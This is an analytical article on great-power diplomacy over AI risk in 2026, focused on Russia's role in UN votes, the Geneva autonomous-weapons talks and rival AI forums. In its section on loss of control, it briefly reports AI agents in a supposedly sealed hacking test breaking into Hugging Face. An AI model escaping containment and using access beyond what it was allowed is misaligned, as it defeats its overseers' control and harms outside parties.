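# Russia, great-power diplomacy and agreements on AI risk

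## What the powers could agree on, and where they talk

Great-power agreements on AI risk are arrangements, from regular talks to treaties with inspections, that rival states use to try to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The great powers here are the United States, China and Russia, which hold the world's three largest nuclear arsenals. The United States and China also build most frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Russia trails both in AI, is under Western sanctions and has fought a full-scale war in Ukraine since February 2022, which gives it different interests in any agreement.

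Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. A year later Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay in human hands. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, an account of the diplomacy of 2026 on the Czech portal Centrum.cz, recalls that agreement as a precedent. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to hold a standing dialogue on AI and to open a line for reporting AI incidents. In November Donald Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin announced a three-way dialogue on nuclear risks. Russia is part of the nuclear dialogue but not the AI one. The two are easy to confuse because Trump and Xi discussed AI in the Chinese city of Shenzhen on 19 November, the same day they met Putin there.

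### Three kinds of risk

Misuse by third parties means that someone outside the governments concerned, such as a criminal gang or an armed group, uses a capable AI system to cause harm. One risk is that such groups acquire AI weapons. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that, before a November 2026 disarmament conference in Geneva, the UN human rights office warned that autonomous weapons aimed at people could come within reach of armed groups and criminal organisations unless states prohibit them. Another risk is hacking. The powers' interests are fairly similar here, since a model that helps a gang shut down a hospital's computers is a problem for Moscow and Beijing as well as Washington. Their interests diverge when one power suspects another of arming the culprits. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions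 should involve humans, Bessent says*, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary and Washington's lead in the AI talks with China, said in November that "dangerous" Chinese models were already being used in cyberattacks.

Loss of control means an AI system acting against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot promptly stop. This was mostly a topic for researchers until July 2026, when an incident gave governments a real case to plan around. AI agents that the American company OpenAI was running in a test of hacking skill, which was supposed to be sealed off, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers.

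A laboratory's accident becomes a diplomatic matter when it affects another country. If the target had been a Chinese ministry or a Russian power company, its defenders would have seen an intrusion by an American company's systems and could not have been sure whether it was an accident or an attack ordered by the US government.

The third danger is military accident or escalation, which can happen without a criminal or a runaway system. Armies use AI to pick out objects in drone footage, sift intelligence and rate possible threats. A wrong output, or a right one that an officer acts on too fast, can start or widen a fight. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said that commanders could come to lean on machine recommendations under the pressure of war unless states define which decisions must stay with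 people. Liao also acknowledged that analysts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error would trigger or prolong a war, so the danger is plausible but has been worked out in less detail than others that military planners study.

The worst version of this risk involves nuclear command and control, the people, sensors and communications through which a state orders or prevents nuclear use. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. An officer trained to trust a faster and usually better machine might not hesitate as Petrov did. Machines with authority to launch are a concern, but so is software that only filters warnings, because it can mislead the person who decides whether to launch.

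The three dangers require different agreements. States can guard their models against misuse and share warnings while competing as hard as before. Protecting against loss of control slows developers down, because they have to test their models and sometimes stop development, and whoever stops first fears falling behind. A military agreement is harder still, because each side would have to limit tools it is building to counter the other.

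### How precaution comes to look like a threat

Scholars of international relations call this last difficulty the security dilemma. One state's defensive preparations look threatening to another, which responds in kind, and both may end up less safe than before. This can happen even when neither side wants a war, because neither can be sure of the other's intentions.

AI chips are a current example. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent compute, the processing power used to train and run AI. Bessent described the American technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. By his account, China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy under licence and was trying to build its own supply. A measure that Washington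 regards as protection thus gives Beijing a reason to do without American suppliers, which would weaken Washington's hold over what China can build. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, seems aware of how the policy looks to Beijing. In early December he told an audience that the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China", but he also insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region, The Korea Times reports in *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

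Colby said that Washington wants "strategic stability". Strictly, the phrase means that no nuclear power gains by striking first or by racing to build more weapons. The three presidents used it in their joint statement of 19 November, alongside the old formula that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Colby seems to have meant something looser, a steady relationship with a strong rival. The strict sense is the one that matters for AI. If better data analysis let one power find the other's missile submarines, or if the other merely believed that it could, both would have more reason to strike early in a crisis, even if neither had added a warhead.

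### Five levels of commitment

"Agreement" covers promises of very different weight. It helps to sort them by what a state gives up.

1. Dialogue: officials meet to compare views and bind themselves to nothing further. Example: the US-China talks on AI that began in September 2026.
2. Incident channel: an agreed line through which governments tell each other about an AI accident or attack. Example: the line that Washington and Beijing agreed on during Xi's state visit that same month.
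3. Confidence-building measure: a step such as notification or data exchange that lowers the risk of misreading without limiting capability. Example: the US-China Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which officers met in Shanghai in November 2026 to discuss how to avoid unsafe encounters.
4. Rule of conduct: a promise to do something, or to refrain from it, with no agreed means of checking. Example: the understanding between Trump and Xi that no major military operation should start without a human involved.
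5. Verified limit: a cap on what a state may possess, test, deploy or use, with means for the other side to check. Example: New START, which held the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed inspections.

Arms control means agreed limits on the possession, testing, deployment or use of weapons. Its fullest form is a verified limit, where each party can check that the others are keeping the agreement. New START expired in February 2026 with no successor (Hilotin, 2026, *'No winners in nuclear war'*). No powers have agreed on a verified limit for AI.

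Measures further down the list require states to share more secrets and give up more freedom, but states do not have to adopt them in order. The United States and China announced their incident channel without saying which incidents would warrant a call or what each side would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Less than two months later, Bessent announced a rule of conduct for military AI, which on its face is a far greater commitment.

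A promise's place on a ranked list of promises is a poor guide to how firmly it is drafted. The military rule appears in no written statement from the talks, and Centrum.cz asks whether a commander satisfies it by approving a whole operation or has to confirm every strike. An incident channel with a clear list of triggers, tested every month, might well do more for safety than a rule that each side interprets in its own way.

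### The forums in December 2026

Talks on AI risk take place in at least eight forums. Some are open to every state, and others only to states that a host or leading power selects. The topics range from chip supply to nuclear weapons.

The first session of the US-China dialogue on AI took place within the two countries' trade consultations, China's commerce ministry told reporters, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials of the two governments had met on AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024. In Taiwan, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* named Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng as joint chairs and gave 27 November as the date for the next round. American statements call the talks a dialogue on "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's preferred name for AI as a whole, while Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) calls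 the same talks a dialogue on "artificial intelligence". Bessent has said that the two sides will share methods of testing models and open the alert line, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The Geneva talks are much older and slower. They cover lethal autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without human intervention, and are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. After more than ten years of discussion, the parties agreed in November to spend two more drafting an instrument, but left open whether it will be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so a single party can hold up an agreement.

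China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and the United States leads Pax Silica, a grouping on chips and AI supply chains. The two are the nearest thing to rival clubs. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said in an interview reported by the Russian state news service Vesti in August 2026 that Russia had taken part in WAICO's launch as a founder. He has also described WAICO as open to all. He is an interested party on both points.

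| Forum | Members | Purpose | Russia's status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits since Bletchley Park (2023) | Governments that each host invites, with companies and researchers | Joint statements on AI, at first on safety and later on a wider agenda | Did not sign the Bletchley Declaration; each later host has drawn up its own guest list |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Panel: 40 experts serving in a personal capacity. Dialogue: all UN member states | The panel assesses evidence; the dialogue lets governments discuss it | Entitled to take part as a UN member |
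| Geneva talks on autonomous weapons | Parties to the 1980 convention, more than 120 states | Draft an instrument within two years, legal force undecided | Party, and able to block consensus |
| REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) | Governments that the hosts invite; the Netherlands and South Korea began the series | Voluntary principles for military AI | Outside: the Dutch hosts did not invite it in 2023, and it has endorsed none of the declarations |
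| WAICO | States that join the Chinese-led body | Cooperation on AI development and governance | Founder, by Lavrov's account in Vesti |
| Pax Silica | The United States and partners, Japan and South Korea among them | Secure supplies of chips and other inputs to AI | Outside |
| US-China AI dialogue | United States, China | Discuss risks and benefits, compare testing, set up the incident channel | No seat |
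| US-Russia-China nuclear dialogue | United States, Russia, China | Reduce nuclear risks and prevent proliferation | Full participant |

Russia has a seat in AI forums where membership is based on belonging to the UN, an old treaty or a Chinese project, or on having nuclear weapons. It is absent from those where Washington or a European host chose the participants. We cannot infer from a government's membership in a forum how it uses its seat.

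The nuclear dialogue is the only one of the eight that includes all three powers and no one else, but for now it has little to do with AI. The Arms Control Association's summary of the joint statement lists nuclear risk, UN reform, petroleum production and criticism of the International Criminal Court. It mentions no commitment on AI and no steps towards managing nuclear risks. Putin said that the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Still, "reducing nuclear risks" plainly covers AI in nuclear command and control, so the three governments could discuss it there without setting up a new forum.

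## Russia's record and stated case

Russia is absent from the US-China dialogue on AI, but it takes part in other talks. It sends delegations to UN meetings on AI, says it helped found WAICO, and sponsored its own General Assembly resolution in November 2026. It also attends talks on military AI, though mostly to oppose new rules. Neither "isolated" nor "obstructive" accurately describes Russia's role in all of these cases.

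| Russia's part | Cases |
|---|---|
| Took part | UN exchange on military AI (June 2026); UN Global Dialogue (July 2026); launch of WAICO (July 2026); Geneva talks on autonomous weapons |
| Had no invitation | REAIM summit in the Netherlands (2023); US-China AI dialogue, which the two governments set up for themselves |
| Did not join, for unclear reasons | Drafting of the American resolution on AI in the General Assembly (March 2024) |
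| Voted against | Texts on autonomous weapons (2023 and 2025), military AI (2025) and AI in nuclear command and control (2025) |

None of these is a clear case of Russia refusing an invitation. The closest is the American resolution of March 2024. Some 120 states, including China, co-sponsored it, while Russia took no part in drafting it, according to the Russian business daily Vedomosti. It is unclear whether the United States asked Russia to join. But Russia helped draft a Chinese resolution on AI that the General Assembly adopted that summer with the support of 140 states.

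### Civilian AI

The General Assembly created the UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue by consensus in August 2025, and Russia did not force a vote, though it could have. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that Denmark's representative, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the consensus.

At the Global Dialogue in July 2026, Russian deputy foreign minister Alexander Alimov offered to share Russian specialists, science and energy with states that want sovereign AI, meaning AI built and run on a state's own models, data and infrastructure. The offer did not commit Russia to any safety measures. News.ru reported that Alimov brought officials, researchers and developers, and that he traced Russian expertise back to Soviet work on machine learning in the 1950s.

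Russia's own resolution followed on 24 November, when the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved a draft supporting the same panel and dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to the daily Kommersant. The sponsors oppose a monopoly on AI by a few states and companies and want developing countries to have wider access to it. They left military uses out of the text, as the Russian state outlet Sputnik notes with approval in *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026).

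The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. China, India and Brazil voted for it. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy envoy to the UN, claimed afterwards that most delegations did not believe the opponents' arguments, the Russian site 72news.ru reported, citing TASS. The vote does not support his claim, since 99 delegations voted against or abstained, 20 more than voted in favour. China's 2024 resolution also sought wider access for developing countries and won far more support, so that aim alone probably did not deter the others. The clauses on sharing technology, as Chumakov himself suggested, or the identity of the sponsor may have deterred them. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

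Russia has also helped fund UN work on military AI. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research opened a centre on AI, peace and security in the summer of 2026, and its head, Robin Geiss, said that all five major nuclear powers had contributed funds, according to ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026). This is a small commitment, but it suggests that Russia does not oppose all discussion of the subject.

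### Votes on military AI

Every member state sits on the Assembly's First Committee, which debates disarmament and sends draft resolutions to the full Assembly for adoption. The resolutions are not binding, but the public votes on them show where governments stand.

| Text | For–against–abstaining | Russia | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, First Committee, November 2023 | 164–5–8 | Against | Neither against nor abstaining | Abstained |
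| Autonomous weapons, Assembly, December 2025 | 164–6–7 | Against | Against | Abstained |
| Military AI, Assembly, December 2025 | 167–5–5 | Against | Against | Neither against nor abstaining |
| AI in nuclear command and control, Assembly, December 2025 | 118–9–44 | Against | Against | Not among the nine opponents |

The 2023 figures come from the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, and the 2025 figures from its *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. These summaries list the states that voted against each text and, in most cases, those that abstained. Where both are listed, any other state either voted in favour or did not vote. For the nuclear text, only the opponents are listed, so China may have voted in favour, abstained or not voted.

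Russia's position did not change between 2023 and 2025, but the countries voting with it did. In 2023 Belarus, India, Mali and Niger joined it in opposition. In 2025 the United States and Israel were also opposed, and India no longer was. Russia held its position before the United States did, so their votes in 2025 do not necessarily reflect a single policy.

The texts asked for rather little. In 2023 the committee stressed the urgency of the problem and asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. The 2025 text on autonomous weapons called on the parties to the Geneva talks to finish the elements of a possible instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The text on military AI set up nothing more binding than an informal exchange of views in Geneva.

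Russia voted against holding that exchange but attended it. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes three days of talks in June 2026, at which participants considered measures ranging from a legal ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. Russia's representative was "adamantly opposed to any binding measures". The United States, which has the most advanced AI, did not attend.

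In the nuclear resolution, the Assembly demanded that human control and oversight be maintained over nuclear command and control, including systems with AI in them, until nuclear weapons have been eliminated. Russia, the United States, Britain and France, four of the five major nuclear powers, voted no. Russia's vote does not show that it rejects the principle of human control. The United States had agreed on that principle with China in November 2024 and still voted against the resolution. A nuclear power may object to a text that presumes its arsenal will be abolished, or to the Assembly telling it how to run its command systems.

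In the Security Council in September 2026, the American representative rejected global governance of AI, while the Chinese side called for restrictions and close cooperation, the Russian technology site CNews reported. Russia's position overlaps with both. Its deputy envoy talks about monopolies much as China's ambassador, Fu Cong, does. But its permanent representative at the UN has said that Russia sees no reason for additional limits on military AI, according to 72news.ru, and on that point Moscow is much closer to Washington.

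The United States and Russia give different reasons for objecting to UN action on military AI. In October 2026, American diplomats argued that the UN is the wrong place to discuss "superintelligence in the military domain", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. When Russia explained its vote in 2023, it complained that the General Assembly was undermining the existing Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

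### The Geneva talks and the consensus rule

Under the consensus rule in Geneva, a chair can declare a decision adopted only if none of the convention's 128 parties objects, so one party can block a decision that the other 127 support.

The rule covers procedure as well as substance. Before delegates can discuss a weapon in a formal session, they have to adopt the rules of procedure and settle which observers may attend. A party that objects to either can hold up the formal meeting, and so weaken an agreement without arguing against it. The others may talk informally while the days booked for the conference run out.

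Russia has used this power repeatedly. At the annual meeting in November 2024, it blocked adoption of the rules of procedure, and delegates lost much of a day before agreeing to continue informally, according to *First CCW meeting after UNGA resolution maintains status quo* (2024) by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. A year later, the parties had trouble finding a chair for the Review Conference, a larger meeting held every five years. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* (2025) called this unsurprising because "some states" had used procedure to prevent debate at earlier meetings.

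Other military powers besides Russia also stood in the way of negotiations. The December 2021 Review Conference also ended without a decision to negotiate, and Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Military Powers Stymie Ban* (2021) blamed the major military powers together. In September 2026, when the expert group finished three years of work on the elements of an instrument, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the group's final report "significantly watered down". RBC-Ukraine reported that month that American and Russian delegates had spent about 15 hours amending a draft in Geneva and had removed a requirement for a person to check targets identified by AI before a strike. Because a Ukrainian outlet has a strong motive to blame Russia, its claim that the Americans were also involved is more credible.

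The Review Conference met from 16 to 20 November 2026. On the first day Russia objected to the presence of observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, which forced the delegates into informal sessions. On Thursday it repeatedly requested changes to the draft report, some in passages unrelated to autonomous weapons, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, published before the final deal. The delegates reached that deal after 4 a.m. on Saturday.

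The states told the expert group to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument within two years, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding. The two-year term was a compromise. A group of seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had wanted a treaty within one year, and the United States had asked for five, according to RBC-Ukraine and *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, a German report reposted by HeadTopics.

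Many headlines blamed Russia for the lack of a treaty. According to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian account of a Guardian report, diplomats who took part in the talks said the Russian delegation had stalled deliberately and in bad faith, while the Americans had sought a text everyone could accept. The diplomats are unnamed, but several outlets describe the same cancelled sessions and procedural objections, so the account of Russia's conduct is fairly reliable.

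The conclusion that Russia alone prevented a treaty is much weaker. The United States and Israel also opposed binding rules (The News International, *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'*, 2026), and under the consensus rule either could have blocked a binding mandate even if Russia had kept quiet. Russia's tactics probably did use up conference time and weaken the wording somewhat. According to Antena 3, China, by contrast, told the conference that it supported a new protocol or was open to one. But China has abstained on the Assembly's texts on the subject, so its support is largely untested.

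The number of states that want a treaty is also easy to overstate. In October 2026, 163 states backed a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, and the German headline about Geneva described them as wanting a ban. At the conference, about 100 states asked for binding rules. They were most of the parties, but under the consensus rule they could not override the objectors.

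Russia also keeps its veto under the mandate. It must consent to every clause the experts draft before the end of 2028 and to any decision to make the result binding. Supporters of a treaty could avoid the veto by negotiating outside the convention, as states did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008, but Russia would very likely not join the resulting treaty.

### Moscow's argument

Russian officials claim that the states ahead in AI want to write the rules for everyone else. Sergei Lavrov made this case in an August 2026 interview reported by Vesti. He blamed Washington, rather than the countries themselves, for the division into American and Chinese camps, and said it was acting this way because it saw China as its main competitor. He described Pax Silica as an attempt to bring as many countries as possible under American rules for AI, from its sale to its military use, and to stop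 them from siding with China. He said such questions belong in a forum open to all, without national or ideological divisions.

In October, Alimov also argued that international cooperation on AI should follow the UN Charter, with equal sovereignty for states, no interference in their internal affairs, and developers who obey the law of the country they work in. He was objecting to Washington's use of the term "super intelligence". In Sputnik's *Russia Concerned About US Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), he called the new term a departure from the principle that AI should serve people and leave significant decisions under human control. He also linked the term to Washington's wish to "win the AI race", which he blamed for concentrating technology in a few hands, making sanctions routine and widening the digital divide.

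The point about the name is weak. A government can rename a technology without changing who controls it, and a few weeks later the same administration announced its understanding with China that people must take part in decisions on major military operations. The complaint about dominance has better support, some of it from Trump. CNews reported that he told the UN the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else in AI and meant to stay there. A state outside the leading group could reasonably suspect that rules written by the leading country will protect that country's position.

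Vladimir Putin wants Russia to build its own AI. At AI Journey, the annual conference of the Russian bank Sberbank, he said on 26 November 2026 that Russia would keep developing sovereign AI, and he proposed public-private partnerships to build data centres faster, according to Defence24's *Russia aims to become an AI superpower*. A few days earlier, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, he had offered foreign partners AI cooperation that would respect national sovereignty and protect data, the Russian site Life.ru reported.

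Putin's sovereignty argument also covers the pace of AI development. At the same conference in 2023, he answered some researchers' calls for a moratorium on advanced AI by saying that nobody can prohibit technological development and that Russia should become one of the world's most welcoming places for it. *Artificial Intelligence Ethics as a Realm of International Discursive Competition* (Pomozova and Litvak, 2025) quotes this alongside Russia's national AI strategy, under which ethical norms "should not hinder the pace of development". If each state decides for itself how fast to go, an international body can do little to slow any of them down.

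Officials are less consistent about where Russia stands. When they complain about leaders, they cast Russia as one of the countries that others want to dictate to. Yet Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy chief of Putin's staff, told a Russia-Africa media forum that Russia was a leader in AI alongside the United States and China, with models perhaps 6 to 12 months behind, Defence24 reports. Pomozova and Litvak, who teach at Moscow universities, cite international rankings from 2023 that put Russia in the third or fourth dozen. Russia has to look capable if it is to help other countries build sovereign AI, but it also has to look excluded when it complains of monopoly.

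On weapons, Moscow argues that no extra limits are necessary. The usual argument for this view, which several delegations made in Geneva, is that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already suffices. It forbids attacks on civilians and attacks on military targets that would do excessive harm to civilians. Commanders and states have these duties whatever weapon they use, so a commander who sends an autonomous drone into a crowded market breaks the law just as one who shells it does. On this view, a new treaty would restrict a technology without protecting anyone the law does not already protect.

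More than 100 states disagree and hold that autonomous weapons raise entirely new problems. Much of the dispute is about prediction. A commander can judge whether an attack will be lawful only if he can foresee roughly what the weapon will hit. He usually can with a shell, but he may not be able to with a machine that chooses its own targets, and after a mistake it may be hard to say who was responsible. The appeal to existing law would be stronger if states agreed on how predictable, reliable and traceable such weapons must be, but the German report notes that all three were missing from the elements that the expert group adopted in September.

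### The warnings and the votes

In October 2026, Alimov warned about an AI race and the loss of human control over significant decisions. But ten months earlier, Russia had voted against an Assembly demand for human control over nuclear command. According to RBC-Ukraine, Russian delegates had also helped remove the human check on targets from the Geneva draft shortly before his warning.

A Russian diplomat could answer that Alimov meant a commercial and political race over who owns the chips and models and who sets the terms for everyone else. Russia's November resolution deals with that race, and its sponsors openly excluded military uses. This answer is partly persuasive, because Alimov talked about sanctions and the digital divide and did not mention drones. But Lavrov did discuss military AI, saying that Russia is concerned by scientists' fears about it and that the Vatican shares this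 concern. The pope has called for firm, legally binding rules on autonomous weapons, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom, but Russia opposes such rules.

Russia does not prefer universal forums in every case either. On civilian AI it wants the UN at the centre and was willing to pass a resolution there by 79 votes to 57. On weapons it objected in 2023 that the General Assembly, with 193 members, was intruding on a convention with 128, and inside that convention it tried to keep observers out. In both cases Russia accepts a forum where it has the same formal status as the leaders in AI, and on weapons it also wants a veto. Many governments would defend equal status as a principle, while a veto serves a state that expects to be in the minority.

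Russia thinks existing law is insufficient in some fields. Since 2008, it has promoted a draft treaty with China against placing weapons in outer space. In October 2026, it put forward a text on cybersecurity that favoured a legally binding treaty built around national sovereignty, PressAfrik reports. France called Russia's conduct incompatible with the principles it was promoting, and Ukraine accused Russia of trying to control or paralyse the UN's new mechanism on cybersecurity. The Russian delegation replied that the charges were unfounded and that its text was neutral.

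On space, Russia has even opposed the softer alternative to a binding treaty. In 2024, Russia and China voted against a draft on norms of responsible behaviour, which the First Committee approved by 166 votes to 8, according to the United Nations' *In Nearly 50 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 15 Drafts*. So a general dislike of binding treaties does not explain Russia's position on autonomous weapons. Russia wrote or co-wrote the texts on space and cybersecurity that it wants other states to accept, and its own resolution on AI leaves weapons out.

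## Why a state in Russia's position might stay out

Russia's objections to rules on military AI need a more specific explanation than dislike of treaties. At least six explanations are plausible, and several could be true at once. Outsiders cannot observe the Kremlin's motives, but they can compare Russia's recorded conduct with the somewhat different conduct each explanation predicts.

### Fear of a frozen ranking

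If every state agrees to stop developing AI at its present level, the leader keeps its lead and the others give up their chance of catching up. A trailing state might therefore prefer a dangerous race to a safe agreement that keeps it behind. In November 2025 Alexander Vedyakhin, first deputy head of Sberbank, compared the countries that can build their own language models to a new "nuclear club", according to Modern Diplomacy's *Russia Says AI Will Create a New ‘Nuclear Club’ of Global Powers*. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised five nuclear states and required every other party to renounce nuclear weapons. Any state that takes the comparison seriously will want to be one of those countries before a similar treaty on AI.

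This fear should make Russia oppose limits on AI while it is behind and object less as the gap closes. But a cap on the most powerful models would bind the United States and China, which build them, and give Russia time to catch up. Controls on the spread of AI, such as export bans on chips, would hurt countries like Russia that depend on foreign technology.

Russia is not competing at the frontier of AI, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the American think tank CSIS. Its developers adapt open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. They use Llama and Mistral from the West and Qwen and DeepSeek from China. A freeze at the frontier would have little effect on these developers, but they would lose a great deal if open-weight releases ended.

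Russian officials complain mainly about access. In October 2026 Alimov, the deputy foreign minister, listed non-discriminatory access to technology, open-source models and resistance to "technological colonialism" among Russia's priorities, the Russian business agency Prime reported. In July Dmitry Peskov, Putin's envoy for digital development, said the world was dividing into layers according to access to AI models and linked this to American and Chinese restrictions on advanced ones, Vesti reported. Neither was objecting to a cap on training. Putin did reject a moratorium in 2023, but a leader worried about Russia's rank would have had reason to support one, since a pause would have bound American laboratories far more than Russian ones.

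The fear also makes sense only if Russia expects its position in AI to improve. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov claimed in July 2026 that Russia was among the top five countries in AI and would narrow the American lead, according to RIA Novosti. The economist Kiselev (2026) disagrees in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, written for Carnegie. He argues that war, sanctions and the emigration of specialists have widened the gap, and that models such as Sberbank's GigaChat are niche products used mostly by the state. He traces the problem to weak property rights and courts, which drive founders abroad. For example, Nebius, set up by the founder of the Russian internet company Yandex, sells AI computing power to Microsoft from the Netherlands.

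If Kiselev is right, Russia would lose very little from a freeze, though Moscow may not see it that way. Putin once said that the country leading in AI would rule the world. In November 2026, according to TASS's *IN BRIEF*, he said that the situation had changed "radically" and that even the latest generation of AI does not guarantee superiority. He may have changed his mind, or he may be playing down the value of leading in AI because Russia is behind.

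Russia's fear of losing rank explains its diplomacy on civilian AI better than its votes on weapons. The General Assembly resolutions that Russia opposed did not limit general-purpose AI, and Russia's army ranks much closer to the world's leaders than its AI laboratories do.

### An army that gains from autonomy now

A drone with software that recognises targets can finish an attack alone after jamming cuts the radio link to its pilot. An army using such drones also needs fewer trained pilots. Russia and Ukraine were both pursuing these advantages in June 2025, but Stepanenko (2025) judged in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that the technology had not yet transformed the fighting.

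An army that adds autonomy to its drones sees the gains on the next flight. The gains from restraint, such as fewer accidents and a lower risk of escalation, come later and are harder to measure, and some of them go to the enemy. If this explanation is right, Russia would resist rules on battlefield autonomy more than rules on other kinds of AI, and its resistance would weaken once the fighting stops.

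The evidence that Russia uses such weapons has grown since Stepanenko wrote. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system in combat, a strike drone called the V2U. Ukrainian specialists who took apart intercepted V2Us found a computer able to run recognition software but no radio equipment that would let an operator control the drones. The drones also flew in groups and apparently used visual markings to coordinate. CSIS is inferring autonomy from wreckage and behaviour, and much of the underlying analysis comes from Ukraine, but the missing radio equipment is hard to explain if the drones were not autonomous.

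In July 2026 a cheaper drone, the Molniya, killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that Russian operators launched the drone towards a petrol station. On-board software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks then picked the exact aim point. The drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians.

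Earlier Russian drones generally needed a pilot to confirm the target, and AI took over mainly in the last part of the flight, according to Mint's *Is Russia using Nvidia minicomputers to power AI drones?*. The drones tested between May and July did not need that confirmation, though people still chose where and when to attack. A treaty that required "human control" without specifying over which step might therefore permit the Zaporizhzhia strike, while one that required a person to confirm each target would forbid it. RBC-Ukraine claims that Russian delegates helped remove such a requirement from the Geneva draft, which is what one would expect if the army's needs shape Russia's position.

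These weapons do not depend on frontier AI. The Molniya's computer was an Nvidia module of a type that sells for a few hundred dollars. Nvidia says it does not sell the product in Russia and cannot track resales. CSIS counted 705 AI-related components recovered from Russian unmanned systems and found that more than half came from companies headquartered in the United States, against less than 9 per cent from China. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine found the same Nvidia module in a new cruise missile, according to its *War&Sanctions* (2026). The agency said only that the module may indicate the use of AI, and the module alone cannot prove it.

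So a US-China agreement to slow the largest models would barely affect what the Russian army is building, while the Geneva talks are aimed directly at it, and Russia has a lot at stake. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* quotes a deputy head of Russia's Unmanned Systems Forces as saying that drones carry out up to 80 per cent of Russian fire missions and that Russian forces hit about 300 targets a day. A Russian officer has reasons to exaggerate, and most of these drones probably still have pilots. But in 2025 the military began systematically collecting drone video and strike results, partly to train AI. Further fighting adds to this data, and a rule against using the resulting software would keep Russia from benefiting from what it gathered in a war with very heavy losses.

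Official doctrine is more cautious than this practice. *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* reports that Russian military thinking requires humans to stay firmly in the loop, and CSIS also found that doctrine leaves formal authority with commanders. Practice at the front may have moved ahead of the theory, or the theorists may be thinking of decisions at headquarters rather than in the last seconds of a drone's flight. Russian law is unlikely to settle the matter, because the draft AI law the government published in March 2026 exempts defence and security.

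Two facts suggest that the war is not the whole explanation. Russia voted against the Assembly's text on autonomous weapons in November 2023, more than a year before the V2U entered combat in February 2025. Ukraine also has the same military need. Its quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, according to its former defence minister, and it has since tested a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea. Yet Ukraine was not among the five states that voted no in 2023. Military need gives Ukraine a motive to resist limits too, but it may have more to lose by opposing them publicly, because it relies on Western governments for weapons and money, and many of those governments support such texts.

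### Trust in the nuclear deterrent, and fear for it

Before New START expired, someone at a Moscow conference asked Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister responsible for arms control, whether Russia could ensure its security in an age of competition over AI. He said it could, because recent work on nuclear deterrence would protect Russia "for decades to come", as Dmitry Antonov reported for Reuters.

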